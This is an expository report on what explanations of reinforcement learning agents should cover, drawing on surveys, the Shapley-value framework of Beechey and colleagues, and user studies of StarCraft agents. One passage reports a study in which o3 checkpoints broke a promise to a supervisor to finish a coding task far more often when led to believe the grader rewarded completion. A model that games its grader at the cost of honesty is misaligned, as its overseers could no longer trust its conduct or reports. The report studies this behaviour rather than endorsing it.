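# What explanations of reinforcement learning agents should cover

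## The agent, its environment and what can be explained

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program to make a series of decisions. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. The reward grades only the action the agent took, without identifying the best one. Developers have used these methods to build programs that play Go and StarCraft, to control robots and to tune language models.

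A modern agent is usually a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable weights, and an engineer can learn almost nothing about why the agent acts as it does by inspecting those weights. Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that looks for other ways to explain agents. Its researchers have to decide what to explain before they can decide how to explain it. A person could reasonably ask about an agent's actions, the reward those actions earn, or the estimate the agent often keeps of how much reward is still to come.

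### One turn of the loop

An agent, such as a robot that delivers parcels inside an office building, observes the current state of its environment at each step. The state consists of features, which Beechey and Şimşek (2025) describe in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* as numerical values for what the agent observes. The robot's features might be its x and y coordinates, its battery charge and whether the door ahead is open. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the features would be the nine squares of the board, each holding an X, an O or nothing.

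The robot then takes an action, for example turning left. The environment returns a reward and a new state, and the loop repeats. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single delivery.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, starts from a more general loop, in which the agent receives only an observation and uses it to update its internal state. The observation may leave out part of the environment, as when a real robot cannot see round corners. The mathematics is much easier in a Markov decision process, where the observation reveals the environment's whole state, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) uses this setting, as do the definitions below.

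People choose the reward. If the robot's designers give it −1 for every move and a further +10 for the move that delivers the parcel, short routes give a higher total reward than long ones. Beechey and colleagues use this scheme in their small grid puzzles.

### Policy, return and value

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. If the robot turns left at a junction three times out of four, π(junction, left) = 0.75. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state.

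The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones usually counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If the robot delivers its parcel in three moves, its rewards are −1, −1 and −1 + 10 = 9. Without discounting (γ = 1), the return is −1 − 1 + 9 = 7. With γ = 0.9, it is −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 9 = 5.39.

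That figure belongs to one episode. The next delivery may go differently, because the policy involves chance or because somebody has shut a door. The *expected* return is the average over everything that could happen, and there are two standard versions of it:

$$v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s] \qquad q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid A_t = a,\ S_t = s]$$

The state-value function v gives the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy π from there on. The action-value function q gives the expected return if the agent first takes a given action in s, even one it rarely takes under π, and then follows π.

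Suppose the left-hand route from the junction takes three moves and the right-hand route five, and that the robot takes no unnecessary moves after turning. Without discounting, q(junction, left) = 7 and q(junction, right) = 5. A robot that turns left three times in four has v(junction) = 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 5 = 6.5. If it always turned left, v(junction) would be 7. The value changes with the policy even though the building stays the same, so a value is always defined for a particular policy.

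### True value and estimated value

The expected return of a policy is a fact about that policy and its environment, whether or not anyone knows it. Researchers can calculate it exactly in a small game, but in a larger one they usually estimate it by running the policy from the same state many times and averaging the returns.

A learned network holds only an estimate of that number, $v^\pi(s)$, usually written $\hat v^\pi(s)$. The estimate can be far from the true value. In temporal-difference learning, a common method, the network corrects each estimate using the next one. Suppose its estimate at the junction is 7. The robot makes a move, receives a reward of −1, and arrives at a square where the estimate is 5. The reward plus the new estimate is −1 + 5 = 4, so the training rule moves the junction's estimate down from 7 towards 4. But if the estimate of 5 was wrong, the correction carries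 the error back to the junction, and in parts of the building where the robot seldom goes, there may be little experience to correct it.

So we can ask why the robot's trips from the junction earn what they do on average and, separately, why the network estimates that average to be 7. Beechey and Şimşek also count a prediction of the return by an observer outside the agent as an estimate, such as that of a dispatcher who watches the robot on a screen and guesses when it will arrive.

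### Why some agents have an actor and a critic

Agents differ in how they connect estimates to actions. A deep Q-network (DQN) takes in the state and outputs an estimated value for each available action. The agent picks the action with the highest value, apart from some random exploration during training. *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this as acting greedily on the value function. Such an agent has no policy separate from its value estimates.

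This works well when there are four directions to choose from, but less well when the action is a steering angle, because the agent would have to search a continuous range for the largest value at every step. Policy methods avoid this search by learning the policy directly. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) points out, the policy can then be a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian. For steering, this is a bell curve over possible angles, and the agent draws an angle from it.

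A drawback of learning a policy directly is that returns vary a great deal from one episode to the next, so a good return is weak evidence that any particular action was good. The agent can judge the action better by comparing the return with a value estimate, which is the return it would normally expect from that state. Actor-critic agents therefore learn a policy and a value function at the same time. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the actor as the policy that selects actions and the critic as the value function. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used method of this type.

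A DQN agent chooses actions using its value estimates, so a large enough change in them immediately changes what the agent does. In an actor-critic agent, the critic shapes the actor during training, but an engineer could delete it afterwards and the robot would make exactly the same turns. Explaining the critic's output after training therefore explains a component that helped train the actor but no longer affects the agent's actions.

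### Three proposed targets

Suppose the robot turns left at the junction and takes another 14 minutes to finish the trip, but its value estimate at the junction corresponded to 9 minutes. If every move takes a minute, 14 minutes corresponds to an undiscounted return of −14 + 10 = −4, and 9 minutes to a return of 1. Someone could want an explanation of the turn, the trip time or the estimate.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) proposes that a full account of an agent needs all three.

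| Question about the robot | Quantity to explain | Name in May 2025 | Name since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did it turn left? | Probability of the action, π(s, a) | Behaviour | Behaviour |
| Why did the trip take that long? | Expected return, v(s) | Performance | Outcomes |
| Why did it expect a shorter trip? | Estimated return, v̂(s) | Value estimation | Predictions |

The question about the length of the trip is a little less precise than the quantity beside it. Fourteen minutes was the length of a single trip. If a cleaner's trolley blocked the corridor that morning, the trolley explains the 14 minutes but almost nothing about the robot's average trip. The framework deals with the average, and expected return does not contain what someone would need to know about one bad morning.

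In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues analysed the policy, the agent's performance and the value function separately, and argued that performance was important and that others had overlooked it. In the first version of the 2025 framework, dated 12 May, the three became behaviour, performance and value estimation. The revision of 31 July kept the name "behaviour" and renamed the other two.

The new names cover more. "Performance" is how well the agent does by the measure its designers chose, while "outcomes" can be any consequence of the agent's actions, such as the next state or the immediate reward. If the robot scrapes the wall on every left turn and the reward has no term for scraped paint, the damage is an outcome but not part of its performance. "Predictions" also becomes broader, so it would include a forecast of where the robot will be in a minute as well as a forecast of its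 return.

The newer terms are broader than the older ones, but the mathematics has not become broader. Beechey and Şimşek keep the newer terms and say that outcomes can refer to many consequences, but they work only with expected return. As long as expected return is the only quantity anyone computes, "performance" and "value estimate" are more exact.

Other researchers divide the subject differently, and some want explanations of things the trio leaves out, such as how training produced the agent.

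### What counts as an explanation

In this report, an explanation has a target, a form and an audience. The target is what is being explained, such as the probability that the agent turns left.

An explanation can take almost any form that tells a person something about the target. Beechey and colleagues give each state feature a number for its share of the credit, using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Other methods highlight part of an image, split the reward into named components, or produce a sentence. These are post-hoc explanations, made for an agent that already exists. The alternative is to build the agent from something readable, such as a decision tree. The 2023 paper sets that option aside on the grounds that readable models often have less representational power and the systems likely to do the most good depend on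 powerful networks.

How useful an explanation is also depends on its audience. An engineer looking for a fault may want to know that the battery reading added 0.3 to the probability of turning left, while an office worker waiting for a parcel would rather hear that the robot had gone to recharge. The second explanation is a stronger claim because it gives a reason for the robot's behaviour, not just a feature's contribution. Beechey and colleagues note that a reader may say how much a feature contributed, but any account of why it did is a hypothesis that still needs a test.

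Explanations also differ in how much of the agent they cover. A local explanation covers one decision in one state, while a global explanation covers the whole policy. The 2023 paper illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. Seeing a pedestrian matters enormously in the few states where there is one, while road markings matter somewhat in many states. A passenger asking about a sudden stop therefore needs a local explanation, and a road authority deciding what to repaint needs a global one.

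Averaging local explanations sometimes gives a reasonable global one, but it can also lose information. If the battery reading adds 0.3 to the probability of a left turn at one junction and subtracts 0.3 at another, and the robot visits both equally often, its average contribution is zero even though it matters at both. To explain performance, Beechey and colleagues vary which features the agent can see. The local calculation hides features only when the agent is in the state under study, while the global one hides them in every state. Even the local calculation covers much more than a single decision, because the return from a state includes all the reward that follows.

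Several kinds of evidence help determine which targets need explaining and whether an explanation of one can serve for another. Surveys of the research show what existing methods explain, and observing people as they watch agents shows what questions people ask. Theory can establish what an explanation of each target must specify and when it also applies to a different target. Exact calculations in small games measure the differences between targets, and experiments on trained neural networks show whether those differences persist in agents too large for exact calculation. Controlled studies test whether an explanation helps people predict, judge or use the agent.

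## Surveys of the research: what published methods explain

Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning sort published methods into groups, and the groups show what researchers have chosen to explain. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, published in the October issue of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Saulières started with the papers discussed in 12 earlier surveys, followed their citations to other papers, and searched Google Scholar for words such as "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent". A paper qualified if it proposed or used a method for explaining reinforcement learning agents, regardless of how often it had been cited. The review stops at 2024, so it includes the 2023 paper by Beechey and colleagues but not their 2025 framework.

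### Policies, sequences and actions

Saulières sorts methods first by what they explain, then by how they explain it. A method may explain the agent's whole policy, one sequence of interactions with the environment, or one action in one state. For the parcel robot, that could mean explaining how it generally gets around the building, last Tuesday's delivery, or the left turn at the junction.

| Target | How the methods explain it | Entries |
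|---|---|---|
| Policy (176) | A readable policy, such as rules or a decision tree | 88 |
| | A readable version of the states, actions, rewards or dynamics | 49 |
| | A summary of the policy | 29 |
| | Visual analysis | 10 |
| Sequence (13) | Comparison with a different sequence | 6 |
| | The most important moments or actions | 4 |
| | A readable version of the actions | 3 |
| Action (90) | The importance of state features | 54 |
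| | Expected outcomes of the action | 32 |
| | Both of these | 4 |

The survey's text gives 31 for expected outcomes, but the rows of its table add up to 32, which also fits the total of 90. The three totals come to 279 because some papers appear more than once.

These totals depend heavily on how Saulières classifies the work. A decision tree displays the whole policy, and a single path through it also explains why the agent took a single action. Saulières counts such work under policies, on the grounds that the readable policy is the main result and the explanation of an action follows from it. If the 88 readable policies were counted under actions instead, the ranking would reverse, with 88 for policies and 178 for actions. By Saulières's own descriptions, at least 30 of the policy entries also come from work with a main aim other than explanation, such as improving the performance of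 hierarchical agents.

### Where performance ends up

All three targets mostly concern behavior. A sequence includes rewards, but the survey has no category for performance, and the methods relevant to it are scattered throughout.

EDGE, a method by Guo and colleagues (2021), belongs to the sequences category. It learns to predict an episode's final reward and marks the time steps that mattered most. For a lost game of Pong, it puts a colored bar under each frame, with red for the moments most important to the loss. Someone would want to know much the same about the robot's 14-minute trip.

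Saulières's category of policy summaries includes a method by Amitai and Amir (2022) that finds the states where two policies differ in performance. The visual analysis category includes a tool that tracks total reward during training. The 2023 paper in which Beechey and colleagues argued that performance needed explaining appears twice under SHAP, a widely used method for approximating Shapley values, once for policies and once for actions.

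Methods in the "expected outcomes" group explain an agent's actions, not its performance. For example, a method might explain a robot's left turn by showing that the robot predicted a shorter trip that way. That prediction doesn't explain why the robot's trips are as short as they are.

### Other ways to divide the field

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) sorts 49 representative papers, chosen from 92 candidates, into three categories. "Feature importance" covers the features behind a single action, and "policy level" covers long-term behavior. "Learning process and MDP" covers the training experiences or parts of the decision problem that led to the agent's behavior. This last category includes work on rewards and dynamics, but the survey leaves out papers that explain only the environment.

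Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, start from a psychological model of how people explain one another's behavior. Their full framework links seven things: perception, expectations, disposition, goal, action, outside events and outcome. They find that most existing work fits a much shorter chain, from perception to action to outcome. They review this work under perception and action, and discuss outcome, which they define as a change in the environment or the agent, only as something those two affect.

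Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sort 15 methods by scope and timing. Scope is global or local, and timing is whether the model is readable from the start or needs a post-hoc explanation. Twelve of the methods are post-hoc. The scheme does not record the target of the explanation, so one cell contains both a method for describing an agent's policy in words and Linear Model U-Trees, which approximate value estimates.

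*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) divides methods by whether they identify important features, states or training data, or make the model itself readable.

| Survey | Behavior | Performance | Value estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saulières | Policies, actions and most work on sequences | No category; scattered among policies and sequences | No category; found in some decision trees, saliency maps and reward methods |
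| Milani and colleagues | Feature importance and policy level | No category; EDGE is with the reward methods | Mostly in "learning process and MDP" |
| Dazeley and colleagues | Action, with perception as a cause | Part of "outcome", which is broader | No category; used to explain actions |
| Puiutta and Veith | Any cell | Any cell | Any cell |
| Cheng and colleagues | Feature level and model level | State level | No category; found in some feature-level methods |

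These categories fit the methods loosely. For example, Saulières puts EDGE under sequences, Milani and colleagues under the reward, and Cheng and colleagues under important states.

The state-level category used by Cheng and colleagues comes closest to a category for performance, because its methods look for the states that most affect how well the agent does. StateMask, one of these methods, trains a second network to find the steps where the agent can act at random without losing much of its final reward, and treats those steps as unimportant. For example, a random move in an empty hall delays the parcel robot by a few seconds, but one at the top of the stairs could end the delivery.

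Researchers had not ignored performance as completely as Beechey and colleagues suggested in 2023. EDGE and StateMask both address it, although they attribute it to moments in an episode rather than features of a state. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues made a narrower complaint. They said that earlier methods based on Shapley values do not explain outcomes, and EDGE and StateMask do not contradict that.

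### The reward as a further target

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a separate category for the reward, alongside the agent's model, the state and the task. Saulières describes an example, an algorithm by Bewley and Lécué (2022) that learns a reward function from people's preferences between pairs of trajectories and represents it as a binary tree. Each branching point tests a feature, and each leaf holds a reward. Bewley and Lécué applied the algorithm to a simulated four-wheeled car that has to reach a target area without hitting obstacles. An engineer can read the tree to see which conditions earn the car a high reward.

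Explanations of behavior, performance and value estimates do not contain this information. An explanation of expected return is based on a given reward function. It might attribute two points of return to the parcel robot's battery reading, but it would not reveal that there is no penalty for scraping the wall.

Dazeley and colleagues give a reason not to count the reward as a target. If an agent has a single preset goal, they argue, users often know the goal or can work it out by watching, and otherwise the developers can state it. The argument seems right for the parcel robot, whose reward scheme fits in a sentence. It is less convincing when the reward function is a network trained on people's preferences, since nobody wrote that goal down. Dazeley and colleagues also accept that an agent with several goals may need to explain why it is pursuing a particular one.

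Another difficulty is that the agent may have learned a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention an agent that learned to run to the right through a level instead of collecting the coin that earned the reward. If the coin always lies at the right-hand end, an agent whose goal is the coin and an agent whose goal is to go right make the same run and earn the same reward.

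Højmark and colleagues ran their own experiments on language models, which during training receive their reward from a grader, an automated process that scores outputs. A model that tries to score well with the grader and a model that does what its developers intended behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of the same model on invented documents. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

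They ran this test on saved checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier checkpoint were 40% and 24%. The gap is more informative than either rate alone because the researchers suspect that both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking overall by making honesty more prominent. The gap also grew over training in their tests of coding style, though the size of the increase varied between tests.

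Whether an agent's objective reduces to its behavior depends on how much of that behavior one counts. Højmark and colleagues measured behavior, but they had to change the model's beliefs to reveal the difference. An explanation that covers only the situations an agent normally meets could be accurate and still not show whose wishes the agent serves. When the reward and the designers' intentions might differ, there is a good case for asking about the objective separately.

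### The environment's dynamics

An environment's dynamics are the rules that determine what happens after each action. In their table, Milani and colleagues list seven papers that use a model of these rules to explain an agent. One of them, by Cruz and colleagues (2019), uses a memory of past episodes to estimate each action's chance of success. A user might learn that one action has an 85% chance of success and another 38%.

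This method reduces to a value estimate. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, without discounting, its expected return is 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure), which is the probability of success.

Saulières describes a causal model that Yu and colleagues (2023) learned from an agent's experience in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The model is a graph whose arrows connect actions, state features and outcomes, so a user can trace how an action leads to a result. *CausalXRL* (2026) applies a similar idea to model-free agents, which learn to act without learning a model of their environment. It produces one causal graph for an overview and local models for "what if" questions about particular situations. It predicted the agents' behavior accurately on four benchmarks.

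Suppose the floor of the left-hand corridor is slippery, and the parcel robot keeps sliding past the office door. The lost time lowers its expected return. But dividing that return among the robot's coordinates, its battery charge and the state of the door would not reveal that the floor is slippery. Beechey and colleagues count the next state as an outcome, and explaining it could cover part of this, but they have not yet extended their mathematics to it.

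The floor is arguably a fact about the building rather than the robot. Milani and colleagues made the same distinction when they excluded papers that explain only the environment. That is reasonable for a survey of agents, but it would not help a technician who wants to know why a sensible action keeps going wrong.

### The training history

A person might also ask which experiences shaped the agent. Milani and colleagues list only two papers on this question. In one, Gottesman and colleagues (2020) look for recorded transitions whose removal would greatly change the value estimates for an agent's starting states. An engineer can use the result to judge whether there is enough data and what kind is missing.

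*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) presents a method for tracing a language model's response back to its training data, which consist of prompts, each with a response that people preferred and one they rejected. The algorithm represents the response being explained as a list of numbers, and ranks the training examples by how closely the difference between their two responses matches that list. It adds the nearest examples one at a time until a weighted combination of them reproduces the list, then outputs those examples and their weights.

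Each method explains one of the three targets. Gottesman and colleagues explain a value estimate, and the language-model method explains a piece of behavior. Both give credit to past data, whereas Beechey and colleagues give it to features of the current state. To that extent, training history is another way of explaining the same things.

An explanation of an agent's final policy does not show how the agent changed during training. The o3 checkpoints became more sensitive to the grader as training went on, and even a complete account of the last checkpoint would not include that fact. Two agents could also learn identical policies from different data. Any explanation that depends only on the policy would be the same for both, so an engineer could not use it to find out how either policy arose.

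The tools for answering such questions are still weak. Cheng and colleagues report that influence functions, which estimate how a model's weights would change if one training example counted for more or were removed, perform poorly on language models. Approximation errors may be one reason. Another is that a change in the weights need not produce a corresponding change in the model's behavior. Milani and colleagues raise a more practical problem with the other paper on their list, by Dao and colleagues (2018). They note that an engineer who knows which experiences shaped a bad decision may still not know how to change the training to prevent it.

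### Agents without a value network

Some agents lack one of the three proposed targets. Cheng and colleagues name PPO, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) as methods for training language models. PPO normally has a critic, or value network. DPO adjusts the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and RAFT samples several responses and trains the model on those with the highest reward. Neither needs a value network, so the finished model may have no component that outputs an estimate of future reward.

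The model could still hold something similar in its internal activity. Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Demircan and colleagues (2024) of how a language model approximates Q-learning, a method built on value estimates. The study used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into simpler parts. But researchers cannot assume that every model holds something like a value estimate, and they have to find it before they can explain it.

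Such a model still has an expected return, which an outside observer can estimate. Beechey and colleagues count that estimate as a prediction, so their third target can still apply without a value network. In that case, the explanation is of the observer's estimate and not of anything inside the agent.

### Papers and needs

A count of papers measures what researchers have produced. A developer can use it to see where there are many methods to choose from. Saulières, for example, lists 32 entries on saliency maps alone. The count also shows which questions few people have tried to answer, such as why a particular episode went the way it did.

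It is much weaker evidence of what anyone needs. Saulières suspects that sequences get little attention because the field has borrowed so much from research on classifiers, and Milani and colleagues also trace a large share of techniques to supervised learning. An image classifier handles one picture at a time, so its explanations cover one decision or the whole model, and there is no episode to explain. Methods for explaining classifiers carry over easily to actions and policies, whether or not those are what users care about most.

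A keyword search can also miss relevant work, because someone who studies which goal a model is pursuing may never call the work "explainable" or "transparent". Of the 238 papers that Saulières counts as directly about explaining these agents, only 55 include a user study. The 13 entries on sequences therefore don't show how often dispatchers, for example, ask about a late delivery.

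## Observation: what people ask about an agent

### Players watching a StarCraft agent

A more direct way to find out what people want explained is to show them an agent, explain nothing and write down their questions. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) did this with StarCraft II, a game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight with armies in real time.

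The 20 participants were undergraduates who had each played StarCraft for at least ten hours. The researchers excluded computer science students because they wanted people who knew the game but not AI. Participants watched a 16-minute replay in pairs so that they would think aloud. They could pause it, rewind it and look around the map. The researchers told them that one of the players was an unfinished AI agent with some flaws. Both players were actually human professionals, because the researchers had found no agent that played well enough.

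Each pair tried to make sense of the agent's decisions and noted the ones that seemed critical to the result. Penney and colleagues then sorted the questions participants had asked aloud, using a scheme Lim and Dey (2009) developed for questions about automated systems. Of the 202 questions, 148 (73%) were about what a player had done or what was happening in the game. Only 21 (10%) were about why a player had or hadn't done something. Two talkative pairs asked 140 of the questions, so the totals mostly describe four people. But among the other eight pairs, 45 of 62 questions (73%) were also about what was happening.

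Some of these "what" questions took effort to answer. In 21 of them, participants asked which units a player had or was building, and one pair needed seven steps through the replay to find out. Another 15 concerned earlier events that participants had missed or forgotten. Someone watching the parcel robot might similarly ask what it is carrying or when it left the third floor.

About half of the "why" questions followed something unexpected, such as a large army sitting idle in a corner. Two pairs who described the play as standard asked no "why" questions. Observers therefore seem to ask for reasons less often when they can already predict the agent, and a newcomer to StarCraft might have asked for them more often.

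The setting also discouraged such questions. Participants could look up what was happening in the replay, but the only person they could ask "why" was a partner who knew no more than they did. Penney and colleagues warn that people may have kept quiet when they didn't expect their partner to have an answer.

### What commentators choose to explain

In *How the Experts Do It*, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017) studied professional StarCraft commentators, who have to guess what their audience wants to know. The researchers took one game from each of ten tournament matches, with 16 commentators in all, and removed jokes and other irrelevant remarks. They sorted the remaining 1,024 explanations by the question each one implicitly answered. Both studies added to Lim and Dey's scheme a category for judgments of how good an action was.

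| Type of question | Penney and colleagues: questions players asked | Dodge and colleagues: questions commentators answered |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, or what is the situation? | 148 (73%) | 595 (58%) |
| What could happen, or could have happened? | 16 (8%) | 376 (37%) |
| Why did the player do that? | 14 (7%) | 27 (3%) |
| How does one play (rules and strategy)? | 9 (4%) | 233 (23%) |
| How good or bad was that action? | 8 (4%) | 112 (11%) |
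| Why didn't the player do something else? | 7 (3%) | 6 (under 1%) |

The commentators' percentages add up to more than 100 because one explanation could answer several questions.

Commentators gave reasons even less often than the players asked for them. Dodge and colleagues suggest that the audience may have known the game well enough not to need reasons, or that the commentators may have had no time to give them, since a reason usually links a current event to an earlier one. Commentators often stated a general rule as a shortcut. One remarked that a player facing enemy units on the other side of the map has to produce more fighters and so fewer workers. That counts as "how to play", but a listener can also infer from it why this player had stopped making workers. The low figure for "why" therefore understates how much the commentators explained.

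Penney and colleagues took the commentators' focus on "what" as a sign that their own participants' questions were typical. The two commentated games they used for this check are also in the larger set that Dodge and colleagues studied, so the two studies are not fully independent. People ask for reasons more often in other settings. In Lim and Dey's study of automated systems that respond to their surroundings, about 19% of the 250 participants wanted to know why the system had acted as it did.

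Dodge and colleagues also recorded which displays the commentators opened. The commentators opened a record of past performance, such as the number of units each player had lost, only 13 times, and 10 of those were shortly after a fight. So people may want performance explained mainly when something has just finished, such as a late delivery by the parcel robot.

The commentators switched to a single player's view of the map 36 times, usually to check what that player's scouts had found. It would likewise make sense to check what the robot could see before criticizing a left turn, because it may not have seen that the door was shut.

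### Reviewing an agent step by step

The US Army devised the after-action review in the 1970s as a way for soldiers to discuss what had happened in an exercise and why. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted it for a person who has to judge whether to rely on an agent. It has seven steps:

1. A facilitator explains the situation and the rules of the review.
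2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The assessor predicts what should happen next.
4. The assessor watches, then describes what happened.
5. The assessor suggests why it happened, notes anything good, bad or interesting, and then sees an explanation from the system.
6. The assessor proposes changes to the agent's decisions. In the first study, the facilitator also asked whether the assessor would let the agent make such decisions for them.
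7. After the last decision, the assessor reviews what went well and badly overall.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat throughout the game. The facilitator asks most of the questions, so the review is poor evidence of what people would ask unprompted. It is more useful for learning what they notice and what they still want to know.

Dodge and colleagues tried the process with 11 students and then with another 22, all familiar with strategy games and without training in AI. The agent played a simplified StarCraft game in which each side buys buildings that produce soldiers, who march along one of two lanes towards the enemy's bases. To choose a purchase, the agent searched through possible moves and countermoves and used a neural network to estimate its chance of winning from the resulting positions.

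Several assessors could not understand why the agent left money unspent. One asked about the winning chances, "Where does the % come from?" Others wanted to see more of the options, including the one the agent rated worst. Some confidently said the agent had a long-term plan to destroy a particular base, although it looked only two states ahead and may have had no such plan.

In the second study, one group saw the agent's possible purchases with an estimated value for each, while the other also saw the future positions the agent predicted. The first group made four criticisms based on the explanation, all about strategy. The second made nine, some of them about false predictions, such as the wrong number of enemy marines. Both groups watched the same agent make the same decisions, so the display probably influenced what they questioned. Similarly, Penney and colleagues' participants had little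 reason to ask about value estimates, because a replay of two human players contains none.

### Looking for faults

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, asked 65 people to find problems in the reasoning of an agent playing the same game. All of them saw the same explanations, but only 33 followed the review process. The researchers told participants that anything they thought was a problem counted as one.

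The explanations contained ten known bugs, which came from the agent's own mistakes, though the researchers had exaggerated some of them. Five were errors in predicting the next state. In one, the agent predicted that a building would produce two soldiers in a round, when the rules allowed only one. The other five were errors in estimating the chance of winning. For example, the agent put its chance above 99% if it bought one marine and at 0.1% if it bought two.

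People who followed the review found 23% of the bugs on average, compared with 8% for the others. The scoring gave credit for locating and describing each bug. Khanna and colleagues say the review made people almost six times as likely to find a given bug, but this figure is an odds ratio, and the average score was about three times as high. People who followed the review also spent longer on the task, which may account for some of the difference.

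An estimated chance of winning is a kind of value estimate. With the review, participants found 21% of the bugs in these estimates and 26% of those in the next-state predictions. So people with no training in AI can find faults in value estimates, at least when the screen shows the estimates and a researcher asks them to look for faults.

Participants could label the problems they found, and some of the labels were close to technical descriptions. One person wrote "overconfidence top lane", which is a complaint about a value estimate.

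### Perceiving, comprehending and projecting

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, start from what people need to know to do their work. They use situation awareness, a concept that first attracted attention in aviation, where pilots had to keep track of what the cockpit automation was doing. In Endsley's (1995) version, a person has to perceive what is around them, comprehend what it means and project what will happen next. Sanneman and Shah turn these into three levels of explanation.

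An explanation at the level of perception has to include what the agent observed and did. For the parcel robot, this could be a low battery reading and a left turn. Sanneman and Shah think the main difficulty is choosing the relevant facts when a system has many inputs and outputs.

For comprehension, an explanation has to link the action to its causes or to the agent's goals. For example, the robot may have turned left because its battery was low and the charger was that way. For projection, the explanation also has to cover other situations, for example by giving the battery level at which the robot would go right. A person told only that the battery reading added 0.3 to the probability of a left turn could not work out that level.

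These levels can apply to each of the three proposed targets:

| | Behavior | Performance | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Which way did it turn? | How long do its trips take on average? | How long did it expect to take? |
| Comprehend | Why did it turn left? | Why do its trips take that long? | Why did it expect to take 9 minutes? |
| Project | Would it turn left with a full battery? | How long would trips take if the left-hand corridor closed? | How long would it expect to take if that corridor closed? |

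Beechey and colleagues' framework mainly addresses the middle row. Most questions that StarCraft players asked belong to the top row or concern the game rather than the agent. Sanneman and Shah based their levels on research on how people work with automation, and other researchers have since applied them to agents. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) tests which levels explanations support, and *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) adapts the levels for people inside and outside a self-driving car.

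The second of these, *Explainability in Automated Driving*, is a proposal about what road users need, based on observing people in real vehicles through video, field notes and interviews after the drive. From these observations, it derives a vocabulary for explaining driving and a set of conditions under which people seek explanations. Passengers have more at stake than StarCraft spectators, and they have to make sense of the car's actions while it is moving.

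### Sorting the questions by target

Penney and colleagues did not sort their questions by target, but their categories allow a rough count.

| Target | Questions players asked | Number of 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Why did or didn't the player do something? | 21 (10%) |
| Performance | How good or bad was that action? | 8 (4%) |
| Value estimate | None | 0 |
| Depends on the question | What could happen, or could have happened? | 16 (8%) |
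| None of the three | What is happening, and what are the rules? | 157 (78%) |

The eight questions about performance fit that category only loosely. One participant asked whether it was worth losing four units on a second attempt at something that had already failed. This question is about an action's expected return, but the participant wanted to know how large the return was, so an attribution to state features would not have helped. *Why did my AI agent lose?*, by Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, adapts the after-action review for more complex environments. Its title is a clearer example of a question about performance, though it concerns a single defeat rather than an average.

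The after-action reviews include the missing questions about value estimates, such as where the winning percentages came from. In a harder case for behavior, assessors also asked why the agent left money unspent. They meant every purchase that would have used up the money, so explaining one purchase would not have been enough. The question still fits under behavior if the quantity to explain is the total probability of all those purchases.

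Most of the 157 questions in the last row call for information rather than an explanation. A dispatcher who asks for the robot's location needs a map. But the dispatcher may need the map before any explanation makes sense, because knowing that the x coordinate affected a turn is little use without knowing where the robot was.

Other questions outside the three targets do need an explanation. Questions about the rules concern the environment. Assessors who inferred a long-term plan were speculating about the agent's objective, and they could not have checked this from an explanation of a single purchase. Assessors also criticized predictions of the next state, which are not estimates of return.

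### What people fail to ask

People can only ask about what they notice. Eight of the ten pairs in the study by Penney and colleagues thought building a new base was a critical decision, but seven of those eight overlooked at least one new base. When something distracted them, it was nearly always a fight or the prospect of one. Participants also stopped noting scouting decisions once the fighting began, even though scouting continued and they had called it important.

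Explanations do not necessarily solve this problem. In the second study of the after-action review, 10 of the 21 people with usable recordings did no more than pan and zoom around the explanation, so they saw only what the designers chose to show at the start. In the study by Khanna and colleagues, everyone who worked without the review missed the same one of the ten bugs.

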